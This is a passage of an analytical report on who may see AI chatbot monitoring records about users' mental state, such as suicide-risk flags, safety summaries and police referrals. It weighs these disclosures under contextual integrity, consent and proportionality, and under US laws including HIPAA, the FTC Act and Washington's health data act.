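# Who may see AI monitoring outputs about a user's mental state

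## What monitoring records about a user's state of mind

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or intended violence, because people tell chatbots things they may tell nobody else, and some families have blamed chatbots for the deaths of relatives who confided in them. When the software flags a conversation, it records a mark, a score or a category. Later steps may add a summary, a reviewer's note or a message to a parent. The term "monitoring outputs" covers everything the scanning creates about users, including the totals a company publishes each quarter.

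The user did not write these records and may never see them. Providers have mostly decided for themselves who else sees them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes companies building their safeguards largely in isolation from one another.

Monitoring users' state of mind is also a recent practice. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress.

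### From a message to a decision

A user who types "I've finally worked out how to make it stop" late at night could be talking about fixing a dripping tap, relieving a ringing in their ears or ending their life.

Software checks a user's messages first. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here roughly "possible risk" and "no risk". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its own classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Such a model typically gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score counts as possible risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) attributes most of the company's failures to block harmful content to classifiers that underestimated severity, and says the company was adjusting its thresholds. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's outline of the whole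 process, also lists reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Some responses to monitoring involve no human. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to a different model. Claude's website shows a banner with helpline numbers. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

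Other conversations get a flag, an automated mark indicating that the text may show a psychological risk, and go to a reviewer. The reviewer is an employee or contractor who reads flagged conversations and decides what happens next. At OpenAI, the reviewer looks at the message, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, within access limits the company sets. A reviewer who saw twenty earlier messages about tinnitus could settle the example above in a few seconds. The reviewer can then dismiss the flag, treat it as low priority or pass it up for closer investigation. If the user has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI may ban the account and any others the user holds, and the user can appeal. In a few cases, the provider alerts a parent or chosen contact, or makes a referral, which means it decides of its own accord to give a user's information to the police.

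The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that, in practice, cannot keep up with the volume of chats.

### What the process leaves behind

No company publishes a full inventory of what it stores at each step, so parts of the table below are inference. For instance, a reviewer who escalates a case must give some reason, but OpenAI's outline mentions only "structured criteria" for the investigation that follows. The risk categories are easier to document. Saltz and Leibowicz quote one from Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta offers to developers, as "S11: Suicide & Self-Harm".

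| Output | What it reveals | Can anyone tie it to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag or score | That software judged a conversation risky, and sometimes how risky | Yes, through the conversation or account |
| Risk category | The kind of risk, such as "S11" | Yes, once it sits beside a conversation |
| Safety summary | What earlier chats suggested about danger to the user or to others | Yes; it has to follow the user from chat to chat |
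| Reviewer's note | A human judgement of intent, pattern and urgency | Yes |
| Account action | That the company ended a chat, paused an account or banned someone, which hints at why | Yes, and the user will usually notice |
| Alert to a third party | That something worrying came up, with few details | Yes, and the recipient already knows the person |
| Access log | Who opened which record, and when | Yes, both the reader and the user |
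| Aggregate statistic | How often something happened | Rarely, unless the count is very small or a news story supplies the rest |

An access log can be revealing even when the conversation itself no longer exists. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a log that reviewers cannot suppress or alter, for certain business customers of its most capable models. Staff cannot read those customers' retained conversations by default and must go through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anyone who reads an entry in the log can therefore infer that somebody probably had a reason to look.

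Aggregate statistics don't expose individual users, but they can contain too little information for outsiders to judge a company's decisions. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the police, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few, an outsider would need at least the number of cases reviewers looked at and what the police found when they followed up. Anthropic gives a little more information on account actions, reporting 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 successful ones. But these figures cover bans of every kind, and possibly few involved a user's state of mind.

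### Why the label can be more sensitive than the words

Worrying about a two-word label may seem odd when the company already holds the entire conversation. Anyone who reads the conversation through will learn far more than they could from any label, including the names, the marriage and the plan.

Someone has to read a conversation to learn what it contains, but a category is a field in a database. A search for every account marked "possible suicidal intent" takes seconds, while finding the same people by reading would take a very large number of reviewers. The label is also short enough to fit in the subject line of an email or a box on a police form, so recipients see it without the twenty messages about tinnitus. It also records a conclusion drawn by the company's software. The user in the example said that something was going to stop, and the software interpreted this as a statement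 about suicide.

A classifier can misclassify text, and even when it is right about the text, its label can be wrong about the person. Anthropic designed its detection to pick up users who want help for someone else in distress, and also fiction with suicide as a major theme. That design is sensible for a helpline banner, because a novelist who sees the phone number can ignore it and keep writing. But if the same flag appears in a file two years later under the heading "self-harm", it looks like a record of the novelist's own state of mind.

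Labels can also become outdated. Saltz and Leibowicz write that suicidal risk isn't binary and that people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. They report that mental health professionals debate how far risk assessment is appropriate, because someone labelled "high-risk" may no longer be in acute distress and may then be harmed by institutions that act on the label. A clinician can ask the person again, but a score stored by monitoring software doesn't change when the person's state does.

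A classification score may be kept longer than the chat it describes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the limit at two years for chats flagged as violating its usage policy and seven years for their classification scores. The company could therefore hold a score for up to five years without the chat needed to check it. The rule may not cover the banner classifier, since a user in despair has not obviously violated the policy and the page doesn't mention that case. It much more clearly covers a flag for planned violence.

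### OpenAI's safety summaries

A flag belongs to one conversation, so monitoring can miss a risk that shows only across several. Someone might write on Monday that they see no point in going on, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a routine question about medicines. The second chat looks harmless on its own. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced safety summaries to address this problem. These are short factual notes about earlier risk signals that ChatGPT can use in later chats.

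A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes the note into account and may try to calm the situation, withhold details or steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should keep considering it. The company says the notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory and are not meant to personalise its answers.

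OpenAI reports that safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. These results come from internal tests on deliberately difficult simulated conversations. They measure how often the model answered as OpenAI intended and don't show whether fewer people came to harm. OpenAI scored the summaries as generally but not perfectly accurate.

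The announcement leaves out details that anyone setting rules on access would need. OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but gives no number of days. It does not say whether reviewers see them when they open a flagged chat, whether other staff can see them, or whether users can read, correct or delete the notes about themselves. The omissions matter because the safety summary is closer to a clinical note than any other output in the table. It is written in prose, concerns a person's state of mind and carries over from one encounter to the next. Its scope could also widen, since OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

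### Harm to self and harm to others

If the example instead read "I've finally worked out how to make him stop", the message may be handled differently. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts, and that it might refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. A suicidal user would get crisis numbers and encouragement to seek help.

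Since then OpenAI has added other ways to notify people about possible self-harm. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert. Adults can name a trusted contact, another adult who agrees in advance to hear from OpenAI if it sees a serious risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the message gives only the general reason, without chat details or a transcript, and may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

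There is a decent argument for treating threats to others differently from self-harm. A threat endangers someone who has no say in the conversation and no way of knowing about it, whereas a user at risk of self-harm is the one talking and may stop. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalisation. Still, the distinction is less firm than it was. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to law enforcement. In July, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced that the company was building a way to contact emergency services when anyone, adult or teenager, seems at imminent risk of suicide in a chat with its assistant, Meta AI. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous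 year.

Psychosis does not fit well under either self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and believes they can now drive around the clock, and admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had updated its default model to respond better to psychosis and mania. The update changes what the chatbot tells the user, but the safety summaries currently cover only self-harm and harm to others.

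The other large providers differ mainly in whether anything leaves the conversation:

- **Anthropic** detects possible suicidal thoughts automatically and shows the banner, which, according to Anthropic, can now lead to a digital safety plan as well as to helplines. It has a separate internal procedure for concerns that reach it from other users or third parties.
- **Google** has its chatbot Gemini show a one-touch link to a crisis hotline, which stays available for the rest of the conversation. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, mention no alert to anyone else.
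- **Meta** runs a dedicated detection system on teenagers' chats and has people check every flagged chat before it alerts a supervising parent. Where the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert.
- **Character.AI**, whose users talk to invented characters, said in December 2024 that its bots would point users to a suicide prevention line when they detected references to self-harm. The parental controls it announced at the same time covered time spent and favourite characters.

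Every use of a monitoring output, except a banner shown to the user, needs a recipient other than the user. Possible recipients inside the company include reviewers, contractors, engineers and safety researchers. Those outside it include parents, trusted contacts, schools, clinicians, crisis lines, emergency services and the police. Courts and litigants can demand records even if the provider objects. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, but doesn't show how many involved a flag or a summary. Auditors and regulators may need some of the same records to check whether the monitoring works, and anyone who breaks into the system could see all of them.

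## How to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate

Most people would feel differently about a suicide-risk flag depending on whether a reviewer, a parent or a police officer read it, even though the words would be the same. The sensitivity of the words therefore cannot be the only test of whether a disclosure is appropriate. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for the difference. Under this theory, people keep their privacy as long as information about them is shared according to the norms of the setting it came from.

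### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, started from surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit cameras and the cards that record what shoppers buy. The leading theories of privacy did not account well for these cases, because if privacy covers only what people keep hidden, someone walking down a street has already given it up.

She proposed instead that every setting has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover which information belongs in the setting, and norms of distribution cover where it may go afterwards. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives medicine as an example of appropriateness, since patients normally discuss their physical condition with a doctor but not their salary. If the doctor told a patient's employer about the condition, that would break a norm of distribution, even though the patient had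 disclosed it freely.

The point about distribution matters for chatbots because the user has already shared the information with a company. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with anyone is then "up for grabs". She describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information mostly goes where people expect, and where those expectations rest on moral and political principles as well as habit. She denies that it is a right to control information or to keep it secret.

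*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters of a norm about information: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The sender passes information about the subject to the recipient, and the sender and recipient each act in some role, such as nurse, landlord or aunt. The information type is the topic, such as a diagnosis or a home address. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information moves, such as confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass it on, or compulsion, which obliges the sender to hand it over. Other transmission principles include need, entitlement, notice, consent and sale.

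Nobody can judge an information flow until all five parameters are specified. Suppose a company's policy allows it to share information "to protect safety". The policy identifies a sender and a loose purpose, but not who receives the information or how much they get. The recipient could be a crisis counsellor or an immigration officer, and could receive one risk category or the whole chat. Flags also complicate the sender's role, because the company is sending a judgement that the user never expressed.

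### From description to verdict

The 2010 book sets out a nine-step procedure. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives a shorter version. The analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that already govern such flows and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst has to evaluate the flow.

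Breaking a norm creates a presumption against the new practice, which defenders can overcome by showing that the practice is morally better than the custom it departs from. They have to consider how it harms or benefits everyone affected, including by shifting power, and whether it respects principles such as autonomy and fairness. They also have to consider how well it serves the purposes of the setting.

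That question about purposes makes the test stricter than it first looks. Doctors normally keep patients' secrets, but they must report certain diseases to public health officials. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum accepts this exception because reporting supports the values of healthcare, and she says she is not just trading the patient's interests against other people's. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to alert someone about a suicidal user needs more than a good cause. The alert must also serve the user's purpose in writing the message, which may have been to find relief or just to have somewhere to say it.

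### One flag, two recipients

In the earlier example, an adult types "I've finally worked out how to make it stop" late at night, and software marks the message "possible suicidal intent". In one version the company sends the flag to a trained reviewer, and in the other it goes straight to the user's local police.

| Parameter | Flag sent to a reviewer | Flag sent to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
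| Sender | The company, through its monitoring software | The company, through its own decision to make a referral |
| Recipient | An employee trained to assess risk, who can't turn up at the door | Officers who can turn up, and may be able to detain the user |
| Type of information | The flag, the message and the messages around it | The flag, plus a name and address, since officers can't act without them |
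| Transmission principle | Need to know, in confidence, to decide what help to offer | The company's discretion, without the user's consent and with no promise about later use |

Only the subject stays the same. Even the "same flag" is different information, because the police version adds an address and omits the surrounding conversation.

People have long-standing expectations about doctors' colleagues and telephone operators, but no established norm quite covers a reviewer who checks a machine's reading of a private chat, so this disclosure needs evaluating. It lets a stranger read what the user wrote on what may be the worst night of their life. The reviewer might find twenty earlier messages about tinnitus and close the case, or see that the user means what they wrote and arrange something better than a standard banner. The disclosure is appropriate if the reviewer sees only the messages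 needed to judge the flag, keeps them confidential and can do something useful with the conclusion. If the company would show the same helpline number whatever the reviewer concluded, the review would reduce the user's privacy without helping them.

Sending the bare flag to the police is inappropriate. It breaks the norms of almost any setting the message could belong to. A doctor or a friend may call for help in an emergency, but usually after listening to the person, and neither would pass on a three-word guess. The benefit is that officers may arrive within minutes. But this disclosure harms everyone whose message the software misclassified, as well as people it classified correctly who needed a nurse and got a police officer instead. Other users may hear about such visits and stop telling the chatbot anything, so the monitoring can't help them either.

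Different facts can reverse that verdict. Suppose the reviewer has read the chat, and the user has named a method and a time tonight and has ignored the helpline. The information is now a human reviewer's assessment of imminent danger, and the transmission principle is need. Calling an emergency service could be appropriate, because it serves the user's survival and no gentler response would arrive in time. There is still little reason to make police the recipient where an ambulance or a mental health team can come as quickly. Whether the law allows or requires the call is a separate question.

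If the message had been about making "him" stop, the person in danger would be outside the conversation. The purposes of the chat alone could not justify a disclosure, so the company would have to rely on broader moral principles, chiefly a possible victim's claim to protection. It would still need a human reviewer to assess the threat.

### A chatbot has no settled setting

The verdicts above relied on norms from medicine and friendship, but talking to a chatbot is neither. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Diamantis explains that when technology creates a new setting, an analyst applying the theory looks for an older setting with similar people and similar information. For chatbots, there are at least four candidates for that older setting.

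Comparing a chatbot to a diary reflects some users' expectation of privacy but leaves out the company's responsibility for the chatbot's replies. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed people who use chatbots for emotional support, and one of them likened having control over what the chatbot keeps to "a locked diary". Only the writer reads a diary, and even a worried parent would need to justify opening one. By that standard, there should be no reviewer and probably no flag. But a chatbot has to process every line in order to reply, and its reply can make a distressed user feel worse, so the company has a responsibility that a notebook manufacturer doesn't.

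Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, where a reader's history stays confidential. A search for a method of suicide might bring up a helpline number, but few people would expect an employee of the search company to follow up. The comparison suits a single question about medicines but is much weaker for a month of conversation about a failing marriage, especially if the system carries notes about risk from one chat to the next.

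Many users go to a chatbot precisely because it is not a friend, so the alerts people expect from a friend, such as a call to the user's partner or an ambulance, may not suit a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for support. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62.4% chose not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least some of those who didn't want to burden others had someone they could have told. An alert to a relative would cause the worry these users were trying to avoid.

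Therapists are the closest match to what the companies now do, because they keep notes, consult supervisors and break confidence when a life is in danger. But they also have training, a licence and professional duties, and they normally explain the limits of confidentiality before the client starts talking. Only 34% of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed wanted AI to act like a therapist. The researchers interpret this to mean that users want selected parts of therapy without its procedures and reporting obligations. Companies can also choose only the parts that suit them, by claiming a therapist's power to break confidence without accepting the duty to keep it.

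The same person may use a chatbot to find a recipe and to talk about despair, so it is safer to test a disclosure against all four analogies (friend, therapist, diary and search engine) than to choose one for the whole product. Sending a bare flag to the police fails under all four, which is good reason to consider it inappropriate. Making an emergency call after a human has found imminent danger is acceptable under the friend and therapist analogies but not under the other two. Routine reading by a reviewer is acceptable only under the therapist analogy. Custom therefore supports the review of flagged chats less than it supports emergency calls, even though review must happen far more often, so a company has to justify review by its results.

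### What users expect

Research on users can show which norms they already hold. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

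Seven of the 21 users assumed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US law that binds doctors and insurers, covered their chats. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies. Thirteen worried about chat logs reaching employers, insurers or other third parties, while five focused on hacking. Nine wanted chatbots to detect conversations about mental health automatically in order to give them more privacy, such as a warning or a chat that disappears afterwards. Companies use similar detection to give more people access to users' chats.

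Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common the mistaken belief about HIPAA is, and a false belief about the law may not be able to create a norm. The belief is weak evidence of what people expect from chatbots as such, but better evidence of how they expect the information to be treated, since one participant argued that sensitive health information should have the same protection whether a chatbot or a counsellor receives it.

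For the 2026 survey, Kwesi and colleagues audited 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy control. They then asked 354 American adults to imagine using a chatbot to talk about anxiety, low mood or tension in a relationship. Each person rated how four of the nine controls would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and their view of how well the chatbot would support them. Options to delete a conversation or a whole account got the highest ratings for willingness. Processing messages only on the user's own device got the lowest, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deletion, partly because many people didn't understand it. The option to keep chats out of model training got the lowest ratings for protection, apparently because it made some people aware of a risk they had not considered.

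These were hypothetical choices, and people in distress may choose differently. Still, the written answers show whom participants had in mind, including a "snoopy spouse", courts and, in one case, police coming to the house because someone had been too honest about their struggles. Fifty-nine participants, about one in six, thought no control would really protect them. Participants also doubted that deletion would remove what a company had inferred from their chats. That doubt is reasonable for flags, because Anthropic's retention rules allow it to keep some classification scores longer than the conversation.

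Varadarajan and colleagues came closer to the question of alerts by asking participants to rank six possible responses to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers also measured how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over responses that kept the conversation going. The score is the difference between the two groups' average ranks, so zero means no preference. It was 1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had, and 0.07 among people with at least two markers of risk. On average, then, the people a handoff is meant for were almost indifferent to it. Fear may be part of the reason,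 since 21.3% of the whole sample had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's and nobody to watch him if the participant went into hospital. A handoff inside the chat is also milder than a message to family or police, so even people who support handoffs may not support alerts.

Public attitudes seem to differ when the risk is violence. The Logic (2026), a Canadian news site, polled its subscribers after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and found that 77% supported making chatbot companies report suspected imminent violence, even though nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy. Those subscribers are not a sample of the general public. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026)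 used a nationally representative sample of 1,454 but asked about broader worries. It found that 79% were concerned about privacy violations and 78% about worsening mental health. At least 57% must therefore have held both concerns, so the public doesn't divide neatly into people who worry about privacy and people who worry about safety.

### Objections to contextual integrity

Nissenbaum calls the basic version of the theory "inherently conservative" because it treats any departure from custom as a problem. She answers that the presumption in favor of custom can give way to a better practice. She starts with custom because long-established practices can balance several needs at once. Election practices, for example, balance a secret ballot, an accurate count and protection from coercion, and a new voting technology can unintentionally upset that balance. AI companies' practices don't warrant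 the same deference, because they are a few years old at most and the companies wrote them. A company shouldn't be able to justify a disclosure by citing its own past practice.

Slow change is harder to judge. Diamantis argues that a firm can shift its practices a little at a time until people expect them, and that these new expectations then become the theory's benchmark. Monitoring has already moved from helpline banners to alerts for parents and trusted contacts, and Meta is building a way to contact emergency services. Each step may be defensible, but if the analyst compares it only with the step before, almost nothing will look like a departure. Comparing every new disclosure with norms from outside the industry, such as those of medicine and friendship, gives at least a more stable starting point.

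It also matters whose customs count. Diamantis cites the researchers Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis built on norms can miss the privacy needs of vulnerable people. In the ranking exercise, for example, people at risk favoured handing users over to crisis services less than the average user did, so a norm based on the average could misrepresent them. Anyone who uses surveys to set access rules should therefore look separately at the answers of people with recent suicidal thoughts, because they are the people the rule will affect, although their preferences don't settle what is safe.

 

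The most damaging objection is that the choice of setting decides the answer. Diamantis argues that if Google's users are like readers in a library, their search histories should stay confidential, but Google would more likely describe them as customers, and advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions. Google could also use the library comparison to demand identification before anyone searched, since Diamantis had to show a driving licence to get his son a library card. A chatbot company could likewise call itself a therapist when it wants to warn somebody, and a search engine when a user asks for confidentiality. In court, the side with more money for lawyers would have a better chance of getting its description accepted.

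Diamantis suggests fixing this by committing in advance to one party's view of the setting. For monitoring outputs, the obvious choice is the user's view, because the records are about the user's mind. A company could write down which setting's norms it accepts before any case arises, and stick to them when they become inconvenient. Adopting the user's view works less well for threats to others, since a user planning an attack would be glad to have the chat treated as a private diary. Diamantis doesn't offer a better theory, and allows that contextual integrity may still be the best one available.

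### Consent and proportionality as rival tests

Under a consent test, a disclosure is appropriate if and only if the user agreed to it. The test's advantage is clarity. A company that never told users about a practice plainly fails it, whereas judging the same practice by contextual integrity would still require some weighing of values.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies can't fix notice and consent, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Someone who accepted the terms in March to get help with a spreadsheet has not meaningfully agreed to a police visit in November. Consent works much better for a narrow choice. A user who names a trusted contact knows who will be told, about what kind of event, and in roughly how much detail, so they have set most of the five parameters themselves.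 Consent works badly for threats to other people, because the user who most needs stopping can refuse.

European courts use proportionality to judge interference with privacy. A disclosure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, would help to achieve that aim, is the least intrusive way to do so, and brings a benefit that justifies the intrusion. Sending an unreviewed flag to the police fails the third condition, because a reviewer could read the conversation first. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is more like a diary or a therapist. But saving a life is so important that almost any single disclosure made for that purpose can look proportionate. Applying the test properly also requires figures on how often flags are right and how often interventions help, and companies publish very few of these.

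The tests can work together. The five parameters specify what would go to whom, consent covers disclosures that a user can sensibly arrange in advance, and proportionality requires a company to look for gentler options when there is no consent. But the tests can also disagree, as they would if a chatbot company offered to tell bus operators which of their drivers had been flagged for suicidal thoughts. Under a consent test, the answer would depend on what the drivers had clicked to accept. Proportionality might allow a discreet note to the operator's medical staff, since passengers' lives are at stake. Contextual integrity would start with a presumption against disclosure, because a message that a driver wrote in search of relief would help decide whether that driver could work. The operator could try to overcome that presumption, but it would have to account for the risk that drivers who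 learned about the scheme would keep driving and stop confiding in anyone.

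## Which laws protect these records

A disclosure can be appropriate and still be illegal, and plenty of inappropriate disclosures are legal. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with hospitals, email services or shops in mind, so the protection a flag gets depends at least as much on who made it as on how sensitive it is. Four questions usually identify the laws that apply:

1. Who runs the service? In the United States, a hospital and a software company work under different rules even if they record the same words.
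2. For whom do they run it? A software company that works for a clinic takes on some of the clinic's duties.
3. Where is the user? Washington State, the European Union and Canada all protect people within their borders from companies based elsewhere.
4. What does the record imply about the person? Suicidal intent is a matter of health almost everywhere, but an intention to attack somebody may not be.

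Several laws can apply to the same flag, and a law may either permit a disclosure or require one. The American emergency exceptions described below only permit a company to tell someone, whereas the laws of individual states can require a therapist to warn a possible victim.

### Why HIPAA rarely covers a consumer chatbot

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to "covered entities" and "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' information for a covered entity. HHS, the federal health department that enforces the law, lists three kinds of covered entity: healthcare providers, health plans, and clearinghouses, which convert health data from one format to another. A provider counts only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer, so a therapist who takes only cash may fall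 outside the law.

A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate under HIPAA, however medical the conversation becomes. For example, JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains that HIPAA does not apply to ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT to which users can connect their medical records, because OpenAI is neither. HIPAA therefore protects a hospital's note about a suicide attempt in the hospital's system, but not the copy that the patient connects to the chatbot. In EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), a lawyer at EPIC, an American privacy group, calls this loss of protection dangerous.

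HIPAA has never protected flags and safety summaries on a consumer chatbot. A label reading "possible suicidal intent" would be protected health information if a psychologist's office wrote it, but not if OpenAI wrote the same label about the same person.

### What changes when a clinic supplies the tool

If a clinic gives its patients an app that chats with them between appointments, a flag from that app is patient information and the vendor is a business associate. HHS requires a written contract that sets out what the vendor has been hired to do. The law firm Holland & Hart's guide, *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, warns clinics that they still need a contract when they use the tool for treatment, and advises them to enter only the information the task reasonably needs.

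The vendor may use or disclose patient information only as the contract allows or as other law requires. Unless the contract permits it, the vendor's engineers can't look through flags for product ideas, and its reviewers can't call the police on their own initiative. A clinic that wants someone to act on flags overnight therefore has to decide who that will be before it signs the contract.

Patients can also ask to see the records that a clinic uses to make decisions about them, a right that users of consumer chatbots often lack. Those records would normally include a flag that changed the patient's care. The clinic can refuse in narrow circumstances, for example when a health professional judges that seeing the record would endanger the patient's life. A flag probably doesn't qualify for HIPAA's stricter rule on psychotherapy notes, because it is produced by software. That rule covers notes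 that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the file.

### HIPAA's exception for serious threats

Section 164.512(j) of the HIPAA privacy rule (current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) lets a covered entity disclose patient information without the patient's permission if it believes in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public. The recipient must be reasonably able to do something about the threat, such as a police officer, the target of the threat, or a flatmate who can take away a suicidal patient's pills. The disclosure must also be consistent with other applicable law and professional ethics, so a stricter state confidentiality rule still applies.

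The regulation presumes good faith if the belief rests on the entity's actual knowledge, or on a credible statement from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. HHS's *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat* adds that the department would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. A clinician who has read the chat benefits from both the presumption and this deference. A classifier score alone is a weaker basis, because software isn't a person making a statement, and a score above a threshold is hard to describe as knowledge of a threat. A clinic with well-tested software might disagree, but it can avoid the argument by having a clinician read the conversation first.

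The same section sometimes lets a provider help the police identify or arrest a patient who has admitted taking part in a violent crime. This exception doesn't apply if the patient made the admission during counselling, during treatment for the tendency behind the crime, or while asking for such help. That limit covers admissions about past crimes, so it doesn't stop a therapist from acting on a threat of future harm.

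### Federal consumer protection

According to the article that EPIC republished, a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, but OpenAI is under no such federal constraint. This is right about HIPAA but leaves out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. If a company promises that only its safety team can see flags and then gives them to its marketing staff, it has deceived its users. Even without a broken promise, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

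The FTC Act is still a weak basis for rules on access. Much depends on what the company promised, and EPIC's article notes that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. The FTC has warned AI companies that quietly loosening their terms for data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive, which partly addresses this concern. But users can't sue under the Act, and it gives them no right to see or correct a flag. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* describes hearings, letters and investigations on chatbot safety in 2025 by the FTC, members of Congress and state attorneys general. This scrutiny may influence companies more than the wording of section 5 does.

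Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs*, another law firm's note, names a second federal rule that matters outside HIPAA, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. It requires companies that offer "personal health records" to notify the people affected, the FTC and, if the breach is large, the media. Since the FTC amended the rule in 2024, the definition of a breach has explicitly included disclosures the user didn't authorise, as well as hacks. An app that sent its users' risk flags to an advertising network without their authorisation would therefore have to notify them and the FTC.

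But the rule defines a personal health record as one that can draw information from multiple sources and that is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. ChatGPT Health seems to fit, since it brings medical records and wellness data together for the user. A monitoring flag fits poorly, because the company creates it for its own purposes and the user may never see it. A company could therefore have to notify users about a leak of their uploaded blood tests, but argue that it need not tell them about a leak of its own guess that they were suicidal. The FTC might well reject that argument, and even if it didn't, the company would still be subject to section 5.

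### State laws on health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took full effect in 2024, comes much closer to covering flags. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This explicitly includes health information that a company derives from non-health information, such as data inferred by algorithms or machine learning. The Act also counts inferring health data as collecting it, so a company collects health data when its software marks a chat "possible suicidal intent", even if the user was talking about tinnitus.

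A company needs the consumer's consent to collect such data, unless the collection is necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. It is unclear whether monitoring counts as necessary. A user who asked for a sympathetic chatbot did not obviously ask for a risk assessment, but the company could argue that it can't offer a chatbot safely without one. Sharing the data with someone outside the company requires separate consent or the same kind of necessity, and an alert to a trusted contact easily meets that requirement.

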